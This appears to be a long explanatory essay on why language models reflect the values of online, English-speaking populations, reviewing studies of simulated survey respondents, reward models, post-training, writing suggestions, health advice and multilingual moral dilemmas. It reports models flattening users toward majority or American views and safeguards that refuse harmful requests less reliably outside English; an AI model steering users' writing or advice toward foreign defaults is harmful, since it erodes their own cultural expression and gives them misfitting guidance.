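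An invented example shows why accuracy is not enough. The figures are the percentages of three groups who attend a religious service every week.

| Group | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20% | 37% | 60% |
| Large village | 30% | 37% | 20% |
| Remote village | 60% | 37% | 30% |
| Average | 37% | 37% | 37% |

Both models get the average right. Model A is off by 17, 7 and 23 points for the three groups, a mean error of about 16 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 even though it treats the groups as identical. Model B's answers differ between groups, but it gives the townspeople the remote villagers' answers.

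Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of asking, the median accuracy was about 0.83, close to Model A's. The median structure score was about 0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation to the real pattern. Chance explains some of the low structure score, because narrow groups contain few respondents and even a perfect model would not match the random variation in a small sample. The score can also overstate a model's performance, because it uses only the distances between groups. A model that put every group in reverse order could still get a perfect score.

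### What real survey answers add

Simulated respondents are cheap, and their answers contain some information. The best models scored around 60 in SimBench on American survey questions, which might be good enough for trying out a draft questionnaire. For a population with little text online, the most promising method is to give the model some real answers and have it predict the rest.

Abels and colleagues did this with the ten WVS items used to build the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on the two scales *The Economist* used. They built each persona from a real respondent, writing one sentence for each of the ten answers. Twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini, then answered 35 other WVS questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results by country. They tested ten countries and territories, most near the edges of the map, such as Ghana, Jordan,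 Japan and Sweden.

In most cases, these value personas predicted a country's average answers better than naming the country or giving demographic details such as age and education. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise predicted poorly. A fairly small number of personas provided much of the benefit, and adding the person's nationality helped only a little more. Apparently, the models could often infer a Ghanaian's other opinions from some of her values, but they lacked the right mix of values for Ghana.

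That mix came from interviews, so the method reduces the number of questions researchers need to ask but still requires them to visit people. It also has an advantage on some test questions, because several of them cover religion, as do the map's items. Abels and colleagues compared value personas only with other prompts, so an ordinary regression using the same ten answers might do just as well.

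Even with value personas, the answers varied too little. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads probability from the likeliest option to the others, but this can also move the average. Abels and colleagues corrected for that by changing each option's probability *p* to a new value proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*) × e^(β*r*)

where *T* is the temperature, *r* is the option's number on the scale, and they choose β to keep the average where it was. Here is an invented case with *T* = 2:

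| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 2.02 |
| Higher temperature only | 19% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 2.13 |
| With correction | 23% | 57% | 16% | 4% | 2.02 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question by checking how much real people's answers varied on the other questions. After this correction, the amount of variation in the model's answers was much closer to that in people's answers. But the correction can't fix a wrong average, and it gives the model no information about which people disagree.

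Survey data can also be used in training, as when da Silva and colleagues trained models further on examples based on Mexican survey answers. Within Mexico, the match with the average improved by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the combined score for accuracy, variation and structure fell by 0.010. Unlike the value personas, which came from individuals, the training examples used the country's aggregate answers, so they contained little about how Mexicans differ from each other.

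### Describing values and holding them

Abels and colleagues asked a Gemma 4 model to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell among the Catholic European countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. When they named a country, the answers moved towards that country's position but did not reach it. A persona prompt therefore seems to adjust the model's usual answers without removing all of its default values.

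The SimBench results support this. Even the best models often did worse than an uninformed guess at predicting how many people believe conspiracy theories or approve of manipulating others. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from expressing such views, even on someone else's behalf. If so, models may have the most trouble accurately reporting the opinions their developers find most objectionable, however much has been written about those opinions.

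Wedgwood and colleagues found, by asking for predictions, that models also have information about local opinion that their ordinary answers do not reflect. A developer could use this information by adding a description of each user to the prompt, but flattening would then affect the user directly. In the district where 70% think parents should choose a daughter's husband, a woman who asks for advice might get the majority's view every time, even if she is one of the other 30%.

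## The people whose ratings train the model after pretraining

After pretraining, developers ask people to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. The raters work online, and so do the company staff who write rules for the model's behaviour. People who are offline are therefore missing from post-training as well as from the web. It is harder to tell how much each absence contributes to the gap between their values and the model's.

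### From choices to a trained model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Ratings come next. A rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula linking scores to choices:

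probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^(*r*_A) ÷ (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two replies. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her sick father for a job in the capital. Reply A tells her to go, reply B tells her to stay, and 90% of raters prefer A. The scores fit these choices when e^(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

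Developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it had before. The best trade-off between the two has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use in their analysis. For two replies it becomes

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B) ÷ penalty strength)

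A tenth of the raters preferred advice B, and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B. With a penalty strength of 1, the odds of A become 9 to 1, so the model gives A 90% of the time. At strength 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, so it gives A 98.8% of the time and B about once in 80 answers.

The starting odds matter too. In the earlier invented collection of a thousand passages, the daughter took the distant job in 900, so a model trained on it might start with a 90% chance of writing that she takes the job.

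| A before training | Raters who prefer A | A after, strength 1 | A after, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

If the raters are evenly split, the model keeps the proportions of the web text. At strength 1, nine in ten raters have to prefer B to bring the model to even odds.

A group with no raters has no weight in this calculation, however strong the penalty is. A stronger penalty only keeps the model closer to text that the group didn't write either. Suppose offline people would choose A 30% of the time. If they made up 24% of raters, their share of humanity, A would win 0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 30% = 75.6% of comparisons. With equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.5, the trained model would still pick A 90.6% of the time. Even perfectly representative raters can therefore produce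 a model that nearly always picks the majority's choice.

### Opinions before and after post-training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions compiled for the study. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people who were politically moderate, had low incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off.

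That roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most were young, white or Southeast Asian, and had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI may have used other raters for the models in the study. And AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the untuned ones, so this kind of training doesn't always cause such a shift.

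OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer. Its answers almost always expressed approval of Joe Biden, a higher rate of approval than most groups of Democrats would give.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 with people in seven countries, using their answers to 245 survey questions. Before post-training, the model was 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian. The chat version was 4.5 points closer. The gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 started 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

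On these figures, nearly all of the gap between Jordan and the United States appeared after pretraining, but comparing models before and after post-training can't establish where the gap came from. Untuned models often answer multiple-choice questions almost at random, which hides any leaning they have. Post-training may also take one of the many points of view that a model learned from the web and make it the default, without adding anything new.

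For three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. The example replies didn't represent the world's languages either. Only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million for Tülu 2 were in Bengali, and another model had none. All four chat models got worse at answering questions about a passage in Bengali, even though two of them improved in most of the languages tested. Getting worse at this task doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values changed.

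### What reward models prefer

A reward model can itself favor some countries over others. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and had a reward model called Starling score the same reply with different countries filled in. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, Starling's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion.

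The chat model trained with Starling showed little of this leaning. Its ranking of countries still resembled that of Mistral, the pretrained model it came from. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training requests contained few questions of this kind, so the reward model's leaning had little chance to affect the chat model. If so, the result depends on the people who write the requests as well as on those who rate the replies.

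Elle tested seven open reward models, including Starling, on OpinionQA. Their opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less schooling, nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The order of the groups by how closely they matched was fairly similar across the reward models, and instructing a model to take a particular group's view hardly improved the match.

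The method may explain part of the contrast. Elle converts scores into percentages, so a reward model that gives every option nearly the same score will seem closest to the groups whose members disagree most, as would a model that answers at random. The data also cover open models, which may differ from companies' private reward models, and most of the data date from 2024.

### Example replies and ratings

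Ratings may get too much attention. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked each version 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change happened early in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, barely changed neutrality but made the model's answers more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the training data, where 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were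 supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions the model expressed.

Later training on two popular preference datasets changed little. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies took much the same position and differed in length or tone. This limits what more diverse raters could achieve. If both replies tell a woman to take a job and one is just politer, choosing between them doesn't let raters in Boston and rural Malawi express different views on whether she should take it.

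Bhatia and colleagues then made 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides. They tried several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. When they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Training with a reward model and a penalty changed support by at most 2 points in either case. A weaker penalty allowed more change, as the formula implies.

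Ordinary preference data can have side effects too. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in an OLMo 3 model rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. They could partly predict the changes from the preference data before training, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled experiment on the make-up of post-training data. They chose survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and made eleven sets of training examples, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% across the sets. They then trained three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set.

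Every model exaggerated the imbalance between groups on the questions the examples covered. If a small group supplied 30% of the examples, fewer than 30% of the model's answers matched its views. This was true even when Liu and colleagues compared full probabilities instead of the most likely answers. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning first, though the larger group still had the advantage. So even if a small group gets its views into the training examples, training can reduce its share.

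A model's slant can also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had slanted models solve school maths problems, then trained smaller models on the solutions. The smaller models picked up some of the slant, although the problems had nothing to do with opinions. Developers who train on another company's outputs, as those using the WildChat dataset do, may end up with models shaped by raters they know nothing about.

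### Whether leanings from pretraining persist

Language models have some moral structure before anyone rates their replies. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguished five kinds of moral language in the internal representations of all seven pretrained models it examined. Post-training rearranged these distinctions but did not create them. However, the threshold for telling them apart was low, and recognising language about loyalty is closer to describing a value than to holding it.

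Christian and colleagues provide better evidence that leanings from pretraining persist. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way.

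To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause of the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. The difference between Gemma and Llama became small with roughly 100,000 preferences or more, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. A pretrained model can therefore influence the result in two ways, through the starting odds in the formula and through the reward model that scores the replies.

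Christian and colleagues compared companies' models rather than populations, and they did not identify what in the training text made one family of models favour love and the other freedom. They also trained their own reward models starting from chat versions that had already been through post-training. Their results make it plausible that a leaning caused by people being missing from the web would persist after training on ratings, but they do not show that such a leaning exists.

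*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study used a Llama model that had received extra training, between pretraining and post-training, on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. The model scored 60% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness cut the score to 36%, while the score after fine-tuning on code was 65%. None of the fine-tuning examples was meant to argue against compassion.

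Seawell and colleagues conclude that coding data preserves such values much better. That holds for supervised fine-tuning, but the results for reinforcement learning are less reassuring. On the full set of 114 questions in several languages, the starting model's score works out at about 44%. Reinforcement learning on code lowered it to 30%, and reinforcement learning on helpfulness lowered it to 15%. The test is also small. The helpfulness examples also lowered the model's score on broader moral questions in English, so the loss may not be specific to compassion.

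How well developers can remove a leaning also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of a Llama model different political leanings, from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture worked for all of them. DPO on a balanced mixture barely moved them, and the most slanted copies needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. But those leanings came from a first round of post-training, and pretraining on trillions of tokens of web text could leave deeper ones.

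These results are compatible if the effect of later training on a leaning depends on what that training covers and how it works. A leaning is likely to last when the later data rarely touch on the subject, as with Starling and the countries, or when the preferred and rejected replies both have the leaning. Training on new example replies can overwrite a leaning quickly, sometimes by accident. None of these experiments compared models pretrained with and without a poorly digitised population's text, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from that text being missing.

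### Wider groups of raters

Several projects have tried to collect preferences from more of the world. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, records what people in 75 countries said to language models and how they rated the replies. Bhatia and colleagues drew their test questions from it. PRISM covers far more nationalities than InstructGPT's raters did. But the organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, so the participants in each country are people comfortable enough online to earn money by answering questions.

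Community Alignment, which Meta researchers released in 2025, collected choices from people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. It offered replies chosen to reflect different values, which addresses the problem of pairs that differ only in style, but participants still made their choices online.

Companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. This gave ordinary people some influence over a document that company staff would otherwise write, but it took place online and in one rich country.

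People who are offline can join such a project only if someone brings the questions to them. An interviewer could read two replies aloud in the local language and ask which is better, much as survey interviewers already read out lists of options.

The interviewer would need to collect people's own requests as well as their choices between replies. A woman in the hills may have no opinion on which of two emails to a landlord sounds more professional. If she asked about her father or her daughter's marriage, developers could write replies that disagree about what she should do, and learn something about her values from the one she chose.

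## Writing suggestions, advice and moral dilemmas in everyday use

People ask language models to finish an email or tell them whether a late period is a cause for worry. Hardly anyone asks one to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10, as a survey would, so a model's survey answers may not predict how it affects people in everyday use. A model whose answers look American might still give a woman in Mumbai good advice, and one with unremarkable answers might change how she describes her own festivals.

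### Indian and American essays, with and without suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever they paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on.

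The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indians ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. Three of the 36 Indians who got suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't. This could be chance, since if three people who like sushi were randomly placed among the 60, all three would be in the group with suggestions about one time in five. Among those with suggestions, 44% wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without, which could also be chance.

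The evidence on style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used an OpenAI model to convert each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, out of a maximum of 1. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which is only slightly better than always guessing "India", since Indians wrote 55% of the emails with suggestions.

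Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect comes from everyone borrowing phrases from the same model. To measure the direction of the shift, the researchers compared people who had suggestions in one country with people who had none in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing towards Indians' by 0.12. But the model had supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians may have moved further simply because they used it more. Agarwal and colleagues argue that heavier use is itself a cultural difference and should not be adjusted for. That makes sense for predicting how Indian writing will change, but it leaves open how strongly the suggestions themselves favour American style.

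Their other main claim, that Americans gained more from the suggestions, is weaker. Writing time fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the two reductions did not differ significantly. Americans gained more only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Anyone who accepts more suggestions tends to score lower on that measure, even if they save as much time.

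The essays show the cultural detail people lost when they used suggestions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with them praised "rich flavors and spices". Errors fell by about the same amount in both countries, so better grammar does not explain the convergence.

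GPT-4o had knowledge of India. When the researchers tried it out, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian. Telling it to "give American suggestions" made little difference, because it already gave them by default. Suggesting Christmas after "My favourite festival is" reflects a guess about who is typing. Replacing worship with warmth comes closer to a difference in values, because it changes the festival's purpose.

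It is unknown whether the writers' own values changed. They filled in a values questionnaire afterwards, but Agarwal and colleagues report only the differences between Indians and Americans, which appeared on eight of ten values. They do cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views.

The study also can't show how suggestions affect people outside the online population. All the participants came from Prolific, the paid-study website that also supplied PRISM's raters, and 85% of the Indians had a degree. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these participants probably know American culture better than most other Indians do, so the effect on others might be larger. The effect also might not arise, because many of those others wouldn't write in English. The researchers didn't compare models trained on different text, so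 the experiment doesn't show that missing Indian text caused the American suggestions.

### Advice that assumes another country

*AI's English Problem* (Kumar and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT and Google Gemini how many seasons there are, and both answered four. West Africa has two main seasons, wet and dry. Kumar and Mukherjee don't name the study or say whether the question mentioned West Africa. If it didn't, the models may be able to describe West Africa's seasons correctly but have answered as if the user were in Europe or North America. Such an answer would be just as useless to a West African farmer asking when to plant, but it wouldn't involve anyone's values.

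The best-documented health example is a test of Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that a Mumbai charity built to answer women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) used 330 questions from HealthBench, a set of conversations from OpenAI with scoring rules written by doctors. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them, and an automatic grader gave it consistently low scores. Two reviewers then read the answers and found that some had lost marks because they were about India.

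| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the scoring rule wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law forbids it; a shawl gives privacy | American legal protections |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Local fish such as rohu, katla and pomfret | A list based on the American market |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; about 150–300 rupees from a pharmacy | American insurance cover and dollar prices |
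| Is a period two weeks late normal? | Common causes, and a test "if there's a chance" of pregnancy | A test if the woman is sexually active |

The first three rows are about facts such as laws, fish and prices, and only the last involves a difference in values. Where sex before marriage is taboo, the vaguer wording avoids suggesting that an unmarried woman is having sex, while still telling her about the test.

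Some of the examples are less convincing. Myna Bolo recommended herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor to a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day. The scoring rule called for examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs require a prescription in India, but they also require one in the United States. They also don't report how many of the low scores were due to American assumptions, and the two reviewers were co-authors working with the charity.

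A faulty test can still lead to worse advice. A developer who chooses between two models by their HealthBench scores may pick the one that quotes American insurance rules. Myna Bolo avoided this partly because it looks up answers in a collection of local information, which is a fairly easy way to supply missing facts. It is harder to write a document that explains how a particular family will react than one that lists the price of a coil.

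Fluency is a separate problem. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 HealthBench questions in six languages. Two medical experts per language scored the answers, except in English, where another model did, so the English results aren't comparable with the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.52 in French. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.66 in both Swahili and French, and 0.61 in Yoruba. Thirty questions are too few for a ranking, but these scores don't simply rise with the amount of text in each language. Because the scoring rules also come from HealthBench, an answer in Swahili could score well and still recommend fish that isn't sold in Tanzania.

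If an AI system that advises farmers mishears a word such as "goat", its advice may be wrong whatever values the model has learned. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that models still perform poorly in languages with very little data, and calls for models that know more about small farms in poorer countries. It also describes a speech recognition model for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, that worked very well after extra training on local recordings. Its accuracy was hard to measure because Gikuyu has no standard spelling, so a correct transcription may not match the reference.

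Family questions combine all of these issues. In the earlier invented case, the model told a woman to take a job in the capital and look into paid care for her father. That advice assumed a fact, that paid care exists in her district, and a value, that hiring a stranger to nurse a parent is acceptable. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study based on workshops with citizens and health professionals in Latin America, explores how systems could take account of a patient's family and community. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a review, the same study argues that economics, infrastructure and local logistics are closely connected with culture in health advice.

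One way to separate the two is to tell the model that the district has no paid carers. If it then advises the woman to stay, the problem was mostly a lack of knowledge. If it suggests moving her father to a home in the capital, its advice probably still puts her career first.

### The same dilemma in 107 languages

A self-driving car's brakes fail, and it must hit either a boy or an elderly man. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas like this, used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages, and gave them to 19 models with the options in both orders. For each language they calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They compared these six shares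 with people's choices:

distance = √(sum of the six squared differences)

The distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to √6 (about 2.45). Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, had an average distance below 0.6.

Models judged differently in different languages. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always chose to spare humans over pets, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. Some of this variation is probably due to wording. When researchers paraphrased dilemmas within a language, two Llama models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions only 76% of the time.

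For most models, the distance had almost no correlation with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues conclude that models are no worse aligned in low-resource languages. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of resources, as Czech and Bengali show, so the result doesn't show whether the distance depends on how much web text a language has.

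As with survey answers, random choices can score well on this measure. Suppose 65% of people would spare the boy. A model that always spares him is 35 points off, while one that picks at random is 15 points off. Random picks score better than always giving the majority's answer whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. GPT-4o mini did badly partly because it nearly always chose the same way. A model that barely understands the Khmer version and picks at random could get a respectable score in Khmer.

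The human choices came from the Moral Machine, a website where volunteers have made about 40 million judgements. People without internet access could not take part. *Small-scale utilitarianism* similarly criticises a later online survey in 42 countries for reaching only literate people with a computer and an internet connection. For the paper's own study, interviewers questioned people face to face in a Nicaraguan village, using pictures and, in some versions, replacing the trolley with a cattle stampede.

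The Nicaraguans readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several, but the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, did so less often than any population studied before them. The researchers who interviewed the Yali think they feared revenge from the victim's relatives. The Yali may therefore have weighed consequences as carefully as the Nicaraguans, and answered differently because they expected different consequences rather than because they held a different principle. Since the two groups' answers differed so much, including more offline people in the human benchmark would not shift it in one predictable direction.

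*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a better benchmark, with judgements collected from people in each of six widely spoken languages. It tested 13 open models and scored agreement from 0 to 1. The score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Arabic and Hindi have the least web text of the six and scored lowest. This does fit the idea that resources matter, but six languages are too few to establish it.

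A score of 0.32 doesn't necessarily mean that the models' answers differ from Hindi speakers' on most dilemmas. On this scale, if two answers are equally common among people, a model that always gives one of them scores 0.33. The models may just have been bad at the task in Hindi. Across the six languages, their decisions had little consistent relation to the values that people had reported, although one Qwen model's explanations showed a difference that might look like local values, appealing more to duty in Hindi and more to consequences in the other five languages.

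Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of an OLMo model for phrases from its answers. About 97% of the web pages matching its English answers were in English, and 89% of those matching its Chinese answers were in Chinese. So text in the local language can influence the wording of an answer without making the answer reflect local values. The researchers caution that these matches don't show which documents caused a judgement.

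In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and had them reason in either language. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgements as the language of the dilemma. Models also tend to be less reliable at refusing harmful requests in languages with little data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English.

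### People who never use the system

A language model can affect people who are not online. A nephew might read his aunt a chatbot's advice about her cough, or a clerk might use a translation program to decide whether a widow qualifies for a pension. A nurse might ask a chatbot about a dose, and the patient might never learn where the answer came from.

Kumar and Mukherjee, consultants to Bhashini, the Indian government's language AI project, report that its speech and translation models are already part of several government services. Only about 10% of Indians speak English, so good translation could help many people who have never used the software themselves. But a bad translation could cause one of them to lose a pension with no way of knowing why.

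Usage figures don't count offline people who are affected by a model's answers to someone else. Suppose a nurse asks a model about three patients a day, two of whom are offline. In a working year of 250 days, its answers affect the care of up to 500 offline patients, but the company's records show one user.

An intermediary can also correct mistakes. According to *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), which covers services such as the farming adviser FarmerChat, field staff and local experts found failures and devised workarounds. A nurse in Mumbai would notice a list of American fish and recommend rohu instead. She is less likely to notice that an answer assumes the patient will decide alone, especially if she was trained to assume the same. Intermediaries may therefore be better at filtering out wrong facts than foreign values.

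People who consult a model for someone else also choose the question. A nephew may ask how to persuade his aunt to move to town, when she would have asked how to manage at home. If he then types her letter to the pension office with writing suggestions switched on, the model may alter her words further. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) proposes reducing this dependence on helpers with forms that work offline and let people with little schooling answer in their own language without help.

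None of the studies discussed here followed advice through to offline people who received it second-hand, so the size of these effects is unknown. Developers are unlikely to learn it from ratings, because the nurse will rate an answer well if she likes it, whatever her patient thought of the advice.

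## Recording people who are not on the web

Several projects now send people with phones to record speakers who are missing from the web. Most of these projects are meant to build software that understands speech in poorly digitised languages. The recordings might also teach a model what the speakers value, but that depends on what they are asked to say.

Project Vaani, a collaboration between the Indian Institute of Science and Google, is the largest of these recording projects. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages from 158,441 people in 165 Indian districts. Companies with local coordinators did the fieldwork. One of them, Karya, says it collected 6,000 hours from more than 24,000 people, and that the project plans to collect over 150,000 hours in total from about a million.

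African Next Voices is a network of African universities and other organisations. The Gates Foundation is its main funder, according to three of its leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025). Its first release held 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*, a blog post by Way With Words, a company that took part, gives a later total of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages. The Kenyan team describes its work in *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026), and the South African team in *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025).

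Togo's government launched Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo") on 2 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026). It begins with a month-long pilot in Ewe, Kabiyè and Moba and is meant to reach 50 languages. Speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers, set up the smallest project, Vavanagi, for themselves (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, *Vavanagi*, 2026).

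| Project | Size | Main task | Pay | Control of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaani | 158,441 people, 31,255 hours | Describing pictures | No figure given | Open licence |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 4,677 people, 3,005 hours | Answering questions, describing pictures, some reading | $16 per approved hour | Open licence, access on request |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | 2,353 people, 3,000 hours | Answering questions, reading | Varies by language | Open licence, with rules against voice cloning |
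| Voix du Togo | Target of 2,500 hours and 300,000 sentence pairs | Reading aloud, translating | Paid, no rate given | Open-source platform |
| Vavanagi | 77 translators, 12,124 sentences | Translating English | 0.10 kina per sentence | The Hula community |

### Who gets recorded

A project can record thousands of people and still miss most of those who are offline. Vaani probably reaches more of them than the other projects do. Its coordinators travelled within each district and looked for at least 800 local residents aged 20 to 70, with a mix of schooling and income. Its use of pictures also works for people who can't read and for languages that have no script. But Pulikodan and colleagues don't list internet use among the details for each speaker, so we can't tell how many were offline.

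In Kenya, contributors recorded themselves with an app that often failed on older, cheaper phones. About 64% of them had been to college or university, and under 3% had only primary schooling. The South African team recruited through digital campaigns, universities and community outreach. Its figures imply that people aged 18 to 29 recorded two-thirds of the clips, and people over 60 recorded 0.4%. The Hula translators all belong to a WhatsApp group. These projects have mostly recorded people who are already online but whose languages are poorly digitised.

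Contributors in Togo register with a phone number, but field agents will collect recordings where phones and internet access are rare, according to allAfrica's *Togo*.

### What each task can capture

Suppose a recording project visits a woman whose daughter has been offered a job in the capital. A model can learn her accent if she reads out "The clinic opens at nine", her words for rope and bucket if she describes a picture of a well, and some grammar if she translates "My daughter works in the city". She could do these tasks for an hour without revealing whether she thinks her daughter should take the job.

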